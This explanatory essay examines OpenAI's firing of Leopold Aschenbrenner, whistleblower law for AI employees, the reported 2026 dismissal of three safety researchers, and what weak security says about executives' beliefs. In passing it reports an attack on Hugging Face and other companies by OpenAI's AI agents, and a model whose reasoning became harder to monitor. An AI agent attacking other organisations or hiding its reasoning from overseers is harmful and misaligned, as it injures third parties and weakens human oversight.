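LawAI finds a gap in this arrangement. An employee who acts in good faith may use the channel, but the law protects him from retaliation only if he also had reasonable cause for his belief, and companies may be able to work out who he is. Anonymity would have given Aschenbrenner little protection anyway, since he had already shown his memo to colleagues and managers.

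The penalty for retaliation is still only $10,000, which LawAI considers meagre for companies of this size. A lawsuit could cost a company far more. According to FindLaw's text, the new whistleblower section also lets a judge temporarily block retaliation while a case continues, but not stop a company from firing someone for unrelated conduct. OpenAI would presumably have described the leak as unrelated conduct.

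### The federal bill

A bill now before Congress would fit the security memo much better. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It covers security lapses that could let foreign entities steal or acquire AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee would need only a reasonable belief that such a lapse existed. The bill would also protect contractors, whom California's law leaves out.

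According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, under the bill a worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or his own boss. If the company retaliated, he could get his job back and twice the pay he had lost. In presenting Grassley's case for the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which it says discourage people from coming forward.

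In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

Congress could also weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a House proposal that, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, would replace the safety laws for advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework disappeared, employees would lose the right to report a breach of it, unless the federal law included an equivalent.

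### His three disclosures under these laws

OpenAI objected to three things Aschenbrenner had disclosed. The table compares the law when OpenAI fired him with the law that would apply if an employee of a large developer made the same disclosures in 2026. It leaves out the federal bill.

| Disclosure | Law in April 2024 | Law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security memo to board members | Probably not protected, unless it alleged a breach of the law | Protected if it reported a breach of the company's published framework or a danger that meets the catastrophic-risk test; otherwise probably not |
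| Brainstorming document to three outside researchers | Almost certainly not protected | Almost certainly not protected |
| Conversation with a think-tank researcher | Almost certainly not protected | Almost certainly not protected |

The memo raises a further problem because neither California law names directors among the people an employee can safely report to. An outside director is not "another employee", so Aschenbrenner would have had to argue that the directors had authority over him. This argument is reasonable because the board could remove the chief executive. It would be stronger if Sutskever, his team leader, was among the recipients.

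Aschenbrenner sent the brainstorming document to outsiders who, as far as anyone knows, had no official power to investigate OpenAI. Removing everything confidential would not have made whistleblower law cover it, because an at-will employer can fire someone for sharing a harmless document. If it did contain a trade secret, his position would have been worse. The conversation at the think tank has the same problem, and a prediction that governments will take over AGI doesn't report a danger or a crime.

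These two disclosures would not have ruined a case based on the memo. If the law had protected the memo, he could have argued that OpenAI was using the document and the policy talks as excuses, and the company would have had to prove otherwise. Without that protection, showing that the leak was an excuse would have helped him little, because an employer can fire someone without a good reason as long as the real reason isn't unlawful.

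There is a sensible reason to leave outside researchers off the list of protected recipients. A company can't take back a document once other people have read it, and an employee may not realise that a competitor would learn something new from a detail he considers harmless. The "right to warn" letter proposed to address this by letting employees take warnings to an independent organisation with the expertise to assess them. SB 53 created no such body. It lets covered employees report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, but LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. An employee who wants to check a technical worry with an outside expert before reporting it still needs the company's permission.

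## How OpenAI treated other employees who raised concerns

Weak legal protection matters most at a company that tends to punish people for giving warnings, and Aschenbrenner's disputed firing alone is poor evidence that OpenAI does this. The closest comparison is OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings around 1 October 2026.

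### Three critics and a leak investigation

Korbak studied whether people can still follow the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the same investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager. She helped lead the company's work on arguing that its models are safe. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three published after their dismissal, she also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development.

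All three had voiced their worries publicly while working at OpenAI. In posts that thezvi collected, Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Wang warned against racing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

They made similar points inside the company. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, available in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak says he objected that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack properly. Balesni wrote a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

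On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but caused it to reveal less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing on the information. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been messaging him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

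OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak. The design of a leading model is the sort of algorithmic secret that Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard. Anthropic promised METR much wider access to its own company but still excluded model designs because of the risk of leaks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. But a company can start an honest investigation and then use what it finds against people it already wants to remove.

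The deleted messages are hard to interpret. Korbak calls the setting that deleted them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using it is weak evidence of a leak. But it also meant that neither he nor OpenAI could produce everything he had written. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. The investigation gave OpenAI another reason to want messages about the attack preserved. All three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source.

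### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said publicly that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say it privately gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". This is compatible with his first account, because Greenblatt was working for METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the company fired her for opening an executive's email.

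According to Financial Express, Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Her phone displayed the executive's messages among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to be removed. If that is all that happened, it is a trivial reason to fire someone. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access, so it must have objected to something Wang did with it, but the spokeswoman didn't say what. She also said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the firings.

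In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Wiblin argues that the reasons given for the firings looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences alone don't show this, because a single investigation can find a different offence by each person. The weakness of the reasons is better evidence, but OpenAI says these were not its only reasons.

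The researchers published their letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation as they worked. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for employees' contacts with safety organisations. They also mentioned rumours that someone had shared a "board-level memo", and said that OpenAI had never raised this with them. Nobody has said publicly what the rumoured memo contained or who was supposed to have received it, so any parallel with Aschenbrenner's security memo is speculative.

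The three went further than their letter and claimed that OpenAI had punished them for their views. According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni said in a post that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

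OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

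If OpenAI did find a more serious breach, the researchers' accounts leave out the most important fact. The company may have a legal reason not to publish it, but that doesn't explain why, as the researchers say, it never told them privately in writing what information they had mishandled. Lawyers sometimes advise employers to write down as little as possible, so this doesn't prove that the accusation was baseless. OpenAI could also publish the policies it calls clear without revealing anything about the three researchers, so that readers could judge whether an employee working with an outside auditor would have known he was breaking them.

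Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. In posts reported by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it had been just "a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer. This is plausible, since investigators under pressure to find a leaker might see deleted messages, lose trust in whoever deleted them, and recommend dismissal regardless of their opinions on safety.

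### What has happened since the firings

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it deserved dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November. No public reply from OpenAI is known, and a letter from individual members cannot compel one.

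California has more power to obtain documents. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The reported claims concern the attacks, not the firings. But if the case goes ahead, evidence could become public about how managers handled warnings before the attacks.

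Also on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its safety work. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not. They had also feared that it would limit the auditors' access, and the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal chat, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

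One of the organisations, Apollo Research, published its terms. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

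These terms make it clearer to some employees whom they may talk to, as the researchers had requested. But an employee who is not on the approved list cannot take a serious concern to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Someone who had just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over outside contacts might decide not to contact Apollo.

### How the two cases compare

| Point | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 |
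|---|---|---|
| Topic of the warning | Theft of weights and secrets by foreign governments | Models that people can't monitor, the pace of AI development, limits on outside auditors |
| Who received it | Colleagues, some leaders and a couple of board members | Colleagues and the public; Balesni also spoke to a board member and a senior executive |
| Sharing outside OpenAI | The brainstorming document, with three researchers | Balesni's proposal, with Greenblatt; Korbak's messages to him |
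| What OpenAI told them, by their account | The leak was the main charge; the HR warning was why it fired him instead of warning him again | Korbak: his communication with METR. Balesni: too much contact with safety organisations. Wang: opening an executive's email |
| What OpenAI denied | That the concerns he raised led to his dismissal | That the decisions were about raising safety concerns or speaking out |
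| What is documented | His interview and OpenAI's brief denials | Their letter and posts, OpenAI's statements and press reports; no public evidence of the alleged breach |

The cases are most alike in what the employees shared. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each wrote a paper about safety, removed what they considered confidential and gave it to outside specialists. Balesni's position seems stronger because he says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, but that permission may not have covered sending a version of it. Aschenbrenner's story was also well known by 2026, so OpenAI's employees should have known not to rely on their own judgement about what was confidential.

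OpenAI should have learned from Aschenbrenner's firing too. It had two and a half years afterward to explain exactly what safety researchers could show to outsiders. If the three are right that policies were still being developed while they worked with METR, OpenAI dismissed people under rules it had not finished writing. OpenAI denies this and says its policies were clear.

The two accounts differ most in how OpenAI reacted to contact with the board. Aschenbrenner says HR reprimanded him for sending board members a memo, whereas Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member as part of work that senior people supported. OpenAI may have become more relaxed about such contact, or it may have mattered that Balesni involved his managers. Balesni's experience makes it less likely that OpenAI punished every employee who took a safety concern to a board member, but it does not show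 that OpenAI treated Aschenbrenner fairly in 2023.

OpenAI also handled the publicity differently. In 2024 its public replies only denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his dismissal. In 2026 it issued an official statement accusing the three of breaking its rules, but privately gave them fewer details than Aschenbrenner says he received. thezvi suggests that OpenAI learned to share less after Aschenbrenner repeated what it had told him, which made the company look worse.

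The 2026 firings are evidence that OpenAI treats safety staff harshly when they share information outside the company. They are weaker evidence that it fires people for their opinions, because a company that strictly enforced confidentiality could have made the same dismissals as one that used confidentiality as an excuse to remove critics. The three dismissals came from a single investigation, so they should count as one further case rather than three.

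### Leike and Kokotajlo

OpenAI did not fire everyone who thought it was neglecting safety. As of mid-May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left. The company had reportedly fired two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, also among the eight, resigned and explained why.

A month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, Leike, one of the leaders of his team, publicly endorsed part of his complaint. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time before he "reached a breaking point". Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI* reports that he also wanted OpenAI to work harder on several problems,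 including security.

Leike too had apparently not signed the employees' letter in November 2023, although he did call on the board to resign. OpenAI kept him in charge of alignment for another six months, which suggests that it wasn't simply getting rid of critics. But his seniority may have protected him, since firing a well-known head of alignment would have caused a much bigger scandal than firing a researcher in his first year. Managers can also weaken a critic without firing him if they control his team's computing power. Leike didn't claim that they had withheld it to punish him, and OpenAI may just have preferred to use it for products.

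Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Nobody has reported that managers threatened his job for saying so. OpenAI pressured him only when he left, through its exit paperwork. His case is good evidence that the company tried to control what former employees said, but not that it dismissed employees for disagreeing.

### Critics who kept their jobs

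Some of the best evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent comes from the people it fired in 2026. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that until the week of their dismissal, employees could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on independent experts. They were accusing OpenAI of changing this culture, so they may have overstated how open it had been. But their own posts support their account, since few companies would tolerate an employee announcing that their industry might well kill everyone.

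According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to pace AI development. Wang was one of them, and no published account says that OpenAI has punished the others for signing. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not fire people merely for asking for slower development.

The petition is weaker evidence about someone in Aschenbrenner's position. Hundreds of people who sign the same petition protect one another, because a company can't fire them all without crippling itself. The request was also general, and Altman himself endorsed the idea of pacing in September. Aschenbrenner wrote alone about a specific failing in another department, and directors then questioned the managers responsible. That was probably much less welcome than a petition.

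Two unnamed employees came closer to what Aschenbrenner did. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carries its report under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The report mentions no punishment, and it describes the two as not authorised to speak publicly, which suggests they still worked at OpenAI. The company says it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

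This case suggests that an employee could warn executives about security without losing his job. But the executives ignored the warning, so their tolerance did little good, and the agents' attack a few months later made the warning look justified. If Aschenbrenner expected managers to respond the same way, he had a practical reason to write to directors instead.

### Which cases reach the public

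The known cases are a misleading sample of how OpenAI treats its critics. Reporters write about the firing of a safety researcher, and members of Congress may ask questions, but no one reports on a manager who grumbles about a complaint and doesn't punish the person who made it. Reporters covered the two employees who emailed executives only because OpenAI's agents later attacked other companies.

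OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether it fired outspoken critics more readily than other employees for the same offence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 400 critics and 4,000 other employees, and that it fires four of the critics for mishandling information. If it also fires 40 of the others for this, it has dismissed 1% of each group, and being a critic made no difference. If it fires only four of the others, the critics were ten times as likely to lose their jobs. Newspapers would probably carry the same four stories in both cases, because they don't report the firing of an unknown engineer over a careless email.

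Even a tenfold difference would not prove retaliation. Safety researchers often need advice from outside specialists, so they have more chances to break confidentiality rules than engineers who never talk to outsiders. A fair comparison would look at employees who shared similar material with outsiders but had not criticised OpenAI. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. If some of them also used Signal or sent out edited documents and kept their jobs, the three would have a much better case that OpenAI singled them out.

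The known cases can also understate mistreatment, and not only because of exit agreements like OpenAI's. A manager can deny a critic a promotion or move him to less important work without anyone outside the company noticing. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns, so a company may have few disputed firings because few employees dare to speak up.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including employees who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer would reveal any undisclosed dismissals, but not how many people gave similar warnings and stayed. To count them, an investigator would need OpenAI's records of internal complaints and what later happened to the people who made them.

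## What the episode shows about how leaders weighed security

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's complaint records, so they have to infer what its leaders thought about security from a few reported facts. Most of those facts are consistent with several quite different attitudes.

The most direct evidence is what Aschenbrenner told Patel near the end of his account of the firing. He said that when he raised security problems, people at OpenAI would tell him that security was "our number one priority", but that "security was not prioritized" whenever the company had to invest serious resources or give something up for basic measures. He didn't name a measure that OpenAI had turned down, say what it would have cost or identify who turned it down. These details matter because he wanted protection that no AI company had, and a security department with a growing budget could still have fallen far short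 of it.

### Five explanations

Perhaps the leaders did not take state theft seriously. That would explain why they spent too little on preventing it, and why an HR employee could, by Aschenbrenner's account, call the fear of Chinese espionage racist. It also fits Situational Awareness, in which Aschenbrenner writes that people at the leading AI companies would say "of course, we'll all be in a bunker" and smirk when he brought up security.

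But indifference doesn't explain the anger. Leaders who thought the threat was imaginary could have ignored the memo, and they would have had no obvious reason to give him a formal warning. Most of the leaders who read the memo called it helpful, which also counts slightly against this explanation, although busy executives may say that about any memo.

Another possibility is that they took theft seriously but put products first. That would explain why Aschenbrenner reported sincere agreement but no money. Other employees met the same response. In a New York Times report that thezvi quotes, Kokotajlo said he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" and the Superalignment team's missing computing power are further examples. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*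 (2024) describes this as a common pattern at technology companies, where executives support a team that studies the harm their products might do, then lose enthusiasm as commercial incentives take over and gradually cut its funding. Some of the team's idealistic members then speak out, as Frances Haugen did at Meta.

A preference for products explains OpenAI's neglect of security better than it explains Aschenbrenner's dismissal, because a company that is merely behind on security doesn't need to punish the person who points this out. It also explains the neglect of demanding measures better than the neglect of easy ones, since leaders who were worried but short of time would presumably have started with the easy fixes. If hundreds of engineers could get around the access controls, as Saunders testified, OpenAI had left at least one fairly ordinary job undone. But even ordinary controls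 slow researchers down, so a fix that looks easy to a security specialist may look disruptive to the person responsible for the next model.

By Aschenbrenner's account, the leaders became unhappy only after he sent the memo to directors, which suggests that they objected to his going to the board. Relations between Altman and some directors were already bad in the autumn of 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who later removed Altman, co-published a paper that October which described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune, she says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Nobody has published the memo's date, but if Aschenbrenner sent it around that time, and if Toner is right, he gave directors a reason to question managers during a struggle over control of the company.

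This explanation doesn't predict the HR employee's alleged remark or the lawyer's question about how much security AGI would need, since both concern what Aschenbrenner thought. Without the leak or some other factor, it also doesn't explain why the company waited several months after the warning to fire him.

thezvi wrote that one could call what Aschenbrenner did "going outside the chain of command", or one could say that OpenAI fired him for whistleblowing "under false pretenses". He told readers to choose, though he plainly favoured the second description. The two are closer than they sound. A manager who objects only to the route still wants to control what directors hear about weak security, whether or not he has a good reason.

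The leaders may instead have wanted to get rid of someone they considered disloyal or abrasive after the events of November 2023. This is the best explanation of the lawyer's questions about loyalty and about what Aschenbrenner did while the board was removing Altman. It also fits his refusal to sign the employees' letter and colleagues' memories that he was hard to work with. But OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, and companies don't usually promote someone they want gone, though the people who resented him may not have approved the promotion. This explanation also doesn't account for the HR warning if he received it before November, since nobody could yet have held the letter against him.

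Finally, OpenAI may have dismissed him to enforce confidentiality, as it told its staff. That would explain the search of his files, the simultaneous firing of Izmailov and the company's strictness in 2026. But it is hard to reconcile with how little he says he leaked, the loyalty questions, and his claim that OpenAI cited the warning over the security memo when it dismissed him.

If OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for showing a planning document to three people, that suggests its leaders cared about protecting information, perhaps too much. But catching leakers is different from defending against spies, and leaders can be very strict about leaks while being careless about theft. A leak to a reporter embarrasses executives the next morning, whereas a foreign intelligence service tries to keep its theft hidden from them.

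Several of these explanations are probably true together. The leaders could have neglected security because they were in a hurry to release products, resented Aschenbrenner for telling directors, and later found a document that broke the rules. But only indifference to theft and a preference for products explain how OpenAI handled security. The others explain how it treated Aschenbrenner, and could be true of a company with excellent defences. His dismissal is therefore poor evidence of how its leaders weighed security. His claim about spending and Saunders's testimony are better evidence, and neither depends on his having been fired.

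### How little an expected fact proves

A fact favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the fact should matter. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two of the explanations, that leaders were indifferent to state theft and that they cared but put products first. It assumes that one of the two is true and that each starts with a probability of 50%.

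Now add Aschenbrenner's report that OpenAI called security its top priority but did not fund it accordingly. Indifferent leaders might well have said this to end the conversation, so give the report an 80% chance if they were indifferent. Give it a 90% chance if they cared but put products first. The probability that they were indifferent is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%.

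The story lowers the probability by only three percentage points, even though it sounds damning, because it was likely under both explanations. Five independent facts of this kind would lower it only to about 36%. Aschenbrenner's facts aren't independent, since they all come from his memory, and if he misjudged his managers once, he may have done so throughout.

By comparison, suppose a budget paper came to light, though nobody is known to have one, showing that the leaders had worked out the cost of stronger protection and postponed it until after a product launch. Indifferent leaders would rarely have bothered to do this, so the chance of such a paper might be 5% if they were indifferent and 40% if they put products first. On those estimates, the paper alone would lower the probability of indifference from 47% to 10%.

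By the same test, it matters little that leaders called the memo helpful, because they could have said so out of interest or politeness. The lawyer's question about loyalty is better evidence about the firing, because OpenAI would be much more likely to ask it if it wanted Aschenbrenner gone than if it only wanted to find out who had received a document. But the question hardly helps to decide whether OpenAI's leaders were indifferent to theft or too busy with products.

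It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. When OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in October 2026, thezvi cited Aschenbrenner's "credible" claim that the reason given for his firing was a pretext as one reason to doubt the company's explanation. In the same post he quotes Girish Sastry, formerly of OpenAI, who wrote that the company offers vague explanations and expects people to forget the story. It is reasonable to consider a company's record, but someone who believes the three researchers mainly because of what happened to Aschenbrenner can't then use their case to confirm his.

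### From weak security to disbelief in danger

Some people go much further and conclude from weak security that AI executives don't really believe their own warnings. The executives say they are building one of the most powerful and dangerous technologies in history. If they believed this, these people argue, they would guard it like a weapon. Since they don't, the warnings must be mostly a way of making their products sound impressive.

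The argument has some force because what people spend money on is usually a better guide to their beliefs than what they say. It holds even if the leaders aren't certain of a disaster. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, said at a Silicon Valley event in June 2024 that even fairly unlikely worst cases deserve to be taken seriously if they would do enough harm, according to The Star. An executive who saw a 5% chance that a stolen model would cause a catastrophe would still have good reason to protect the model.

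The investor Marc Andreessen made the comparison with weapons explicit in March 2024, the month before OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. He was responding to another investor, Vinod Khosla, who had likened AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Fortune (2024) reports that Andreessen listed what such a project would need, including strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Andreessen, who did not claim to have inspected OpenAI's security, said the company had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and that Chinese spies could get in simply by bribing the cleaners to plug devices into laptops.

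Andreessen wrote, "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized," according to another report in Fortune (2024). He is a well-known critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, so he may have meant to ridicule the comparison of AI to the bomb. Someone who is sure the comparison holds should conclude that the government must take over AI's security, but someone who finds that absurd, and who notices that the companies don't behave as if they were building a bomb, may conclude that AI is not like the bomb and that the companies know it.

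thezvi drew a related conclusion from Aschenbrenner's story. He wrote that anyone who appreciated what building AGI meant would think long and hard about security and make it a priority. In his view, OpenAI was avoiding the consequences of its own beliefs. This is a milder charge than insincerity, because people can believe something and still fail to act on it.

Aschenbrenner, the main witness to OpenAI's neglect of security, told Patel that the company really believed it was building AGI and that this "isn't just a marketing claim". As evidence he mentioned a report that Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for chips, which he thought made sense only for someone who believed in AGI. He said people were bothered by the "cognitive dissonance" of believing in AGI without taking some of its other implications seriously.

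His example of a huge chip order is evidence that Altman expected AGI to be powerful and profitable, but not that he thought it would be dangerous or that he expected China to steal it. Someone who believed only the first would spend heavily on chips and very little on security.

### Reasons a believer might still neglect security

The models of 2023 may not have been dangerous if stolen. Daniela Amodei said roughly this about Anthropic's technology in 2024, and according to the Times report in The Star, studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Meta was giving its models away, so there was no need to steal them. An executive could sincerely expect later models to be dangerous and still see little reason for heavy security around GPT-4.

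Aschenbrenner conceded this point about the weights. The reply doesn't address his two other worries, the theft of methods and the years it takes to build defences.

A more serious difficulty for the strong conclusion is that theft also hurts a company that cares only about money. OpenAI's methods are among its most valuable assets, and trading firms guard their secrets for commercial reasons too. Even if OpenAI's leaders privately thought the talk of danger was nonsense, they would still have wanted to stop rivals from copying their work. Weak security is therefore puzzling on either view, so, as in the Bayesian example, it is little evidence for one over the other. Haste, overconfidence or a poor understanding of what spies can do would explain it at least as well as disbelief would.

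The argument still has some force, because a company bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a model to a foreign state would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion. A measure that cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points is then worth $50 million to the company and $5.05 billion to everyone together. If the measure costs $200 million, executives who consider only the company's losses will reject it, while executives who count everyone's losses will buy it. Rejecting it might therefore show that they don't believe the $100 billion figure, but it might equally show that they believe it and don't think their company should pay to protect everyone else.

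Competition gives even a conscientious company a reason to hold back on security, as Aschenbrenner recognised. In an essay on companies' plans for securing their models, AI Lab Watch adds that a company that accepted the delay caused by stronger security could not check whether its rivals were doing the same, because outsiders can't see how secure a company is. It suggests that companies say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. If OpenAI had published such a statement in 2023, it would be much easier to tell today whether its leaders had doubted the danger or had accepted it under competitive pressure.

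Strong security would slow safety research too, according to *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An executive who worried more about losing control of AI than about China might therefore resist tighter security for the sake of safety. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger said that company leaders see themselves as "a few years away from building something they are scared of". He thinks they want something to stop the race but generally don't believe that anything can.

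In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel there was a substantial risk that AI would enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years, though he wasn't certain and said it "could be 50-50". He had told the US Senate the same thing a week earlier. Patel then asked whether Anthropic could stop a determined state from stealing the weights of Claude 2, its best model at the time. Amodei replied that a state "would succeed" if it made the theft a top priority.

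Weak protection against states doesn't necessarily mean that a company's leaders disbelieve their own warnings. Amodei admitted that his own company was vulnerable, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to sound alarming. A determined sceptic could still conclude that he didn't believe his own testimony, but it is simpler to suppose that he was worried and could not yet afford the defences.

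Amodei also said that over the previous few months Anthropic had begun limiting knowledge of each important method to the people who needed it, so that very few employees could leak everything. He said that a company with a thousand people who all knew every secret was guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. His goal was to make stealing from Anthropic more expensive than training a model from scratch, though he admitted that the company hadn't achieved this.

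In 2023 an AI company could restrict access to its secrets without waiting for sealed laboratories or government help. Neglecting such easy precautions is therefore better evidence of a company's attitude to security than lacking defences that could stop a state, which nobody had. If OpenAI considered similar restrictions and rejected them, that would count against its leaders, but the restrictions it had in place when Aschenbrenner wrote the memo aren't publicly known.

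Strong belief can make people careless. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face attack negligent. He thinks its staff probably justified it by the grand goal of creating "a digital God". He allows that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may also have played a part, but conversations with people connected to the AI companies have convinced him that futurist ideas, which he doesn't share, drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. His example concerns AI agents attacking another company rather than spies stealing from OpenAI, but the same reasoning applies to theft. People who think everything depends on reaching AGI first may see any delay, including one for security, as the greater risk.

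### Whose beliefs

All these arguments assume that OpenAI's "leadership" had a single opinion. In 2023 the word could have meant Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Knight or the managers between them and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who told him that security came first, who refused to pay for it or who decided to fire him. If these were three different people, none of them was necessarily inconsistent. The head of security may have wanted more money and failed to get it, while the executive who controlled the budget may never have read the memo. An HR employee's view of Chinese espionage is also weak evidence of what the chief executive thought.

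Belief in AGI was probably widespread inside OpenAI. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that *Situational Awareness* had mostly repackaged what was "already common wisdom" inside the leading AI companies. At least some of OpenAI's leaders had therefore probably heard the case for guarding the technology, but this doesn't show which of them accepted it. The founders created a nonprofit whose directors could dismiss the chief executive, which suggests that their talk of danger was more than advertising. But a sincere fear in 2015 could have faded by 2023, when the company had a very successful product to sell.

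Even proof that every executive was insincere would not settle whether AI is dangerous. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book that warns against building superintelligence, points out that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Insiders have information that outsiders lack, so their private doubts would be worth knowing. But in 2023 neither the executives nor their critics could observe a superintelligence, and a mistaken executive could have left a dangerous technology unguarded as easily as a cynical one.
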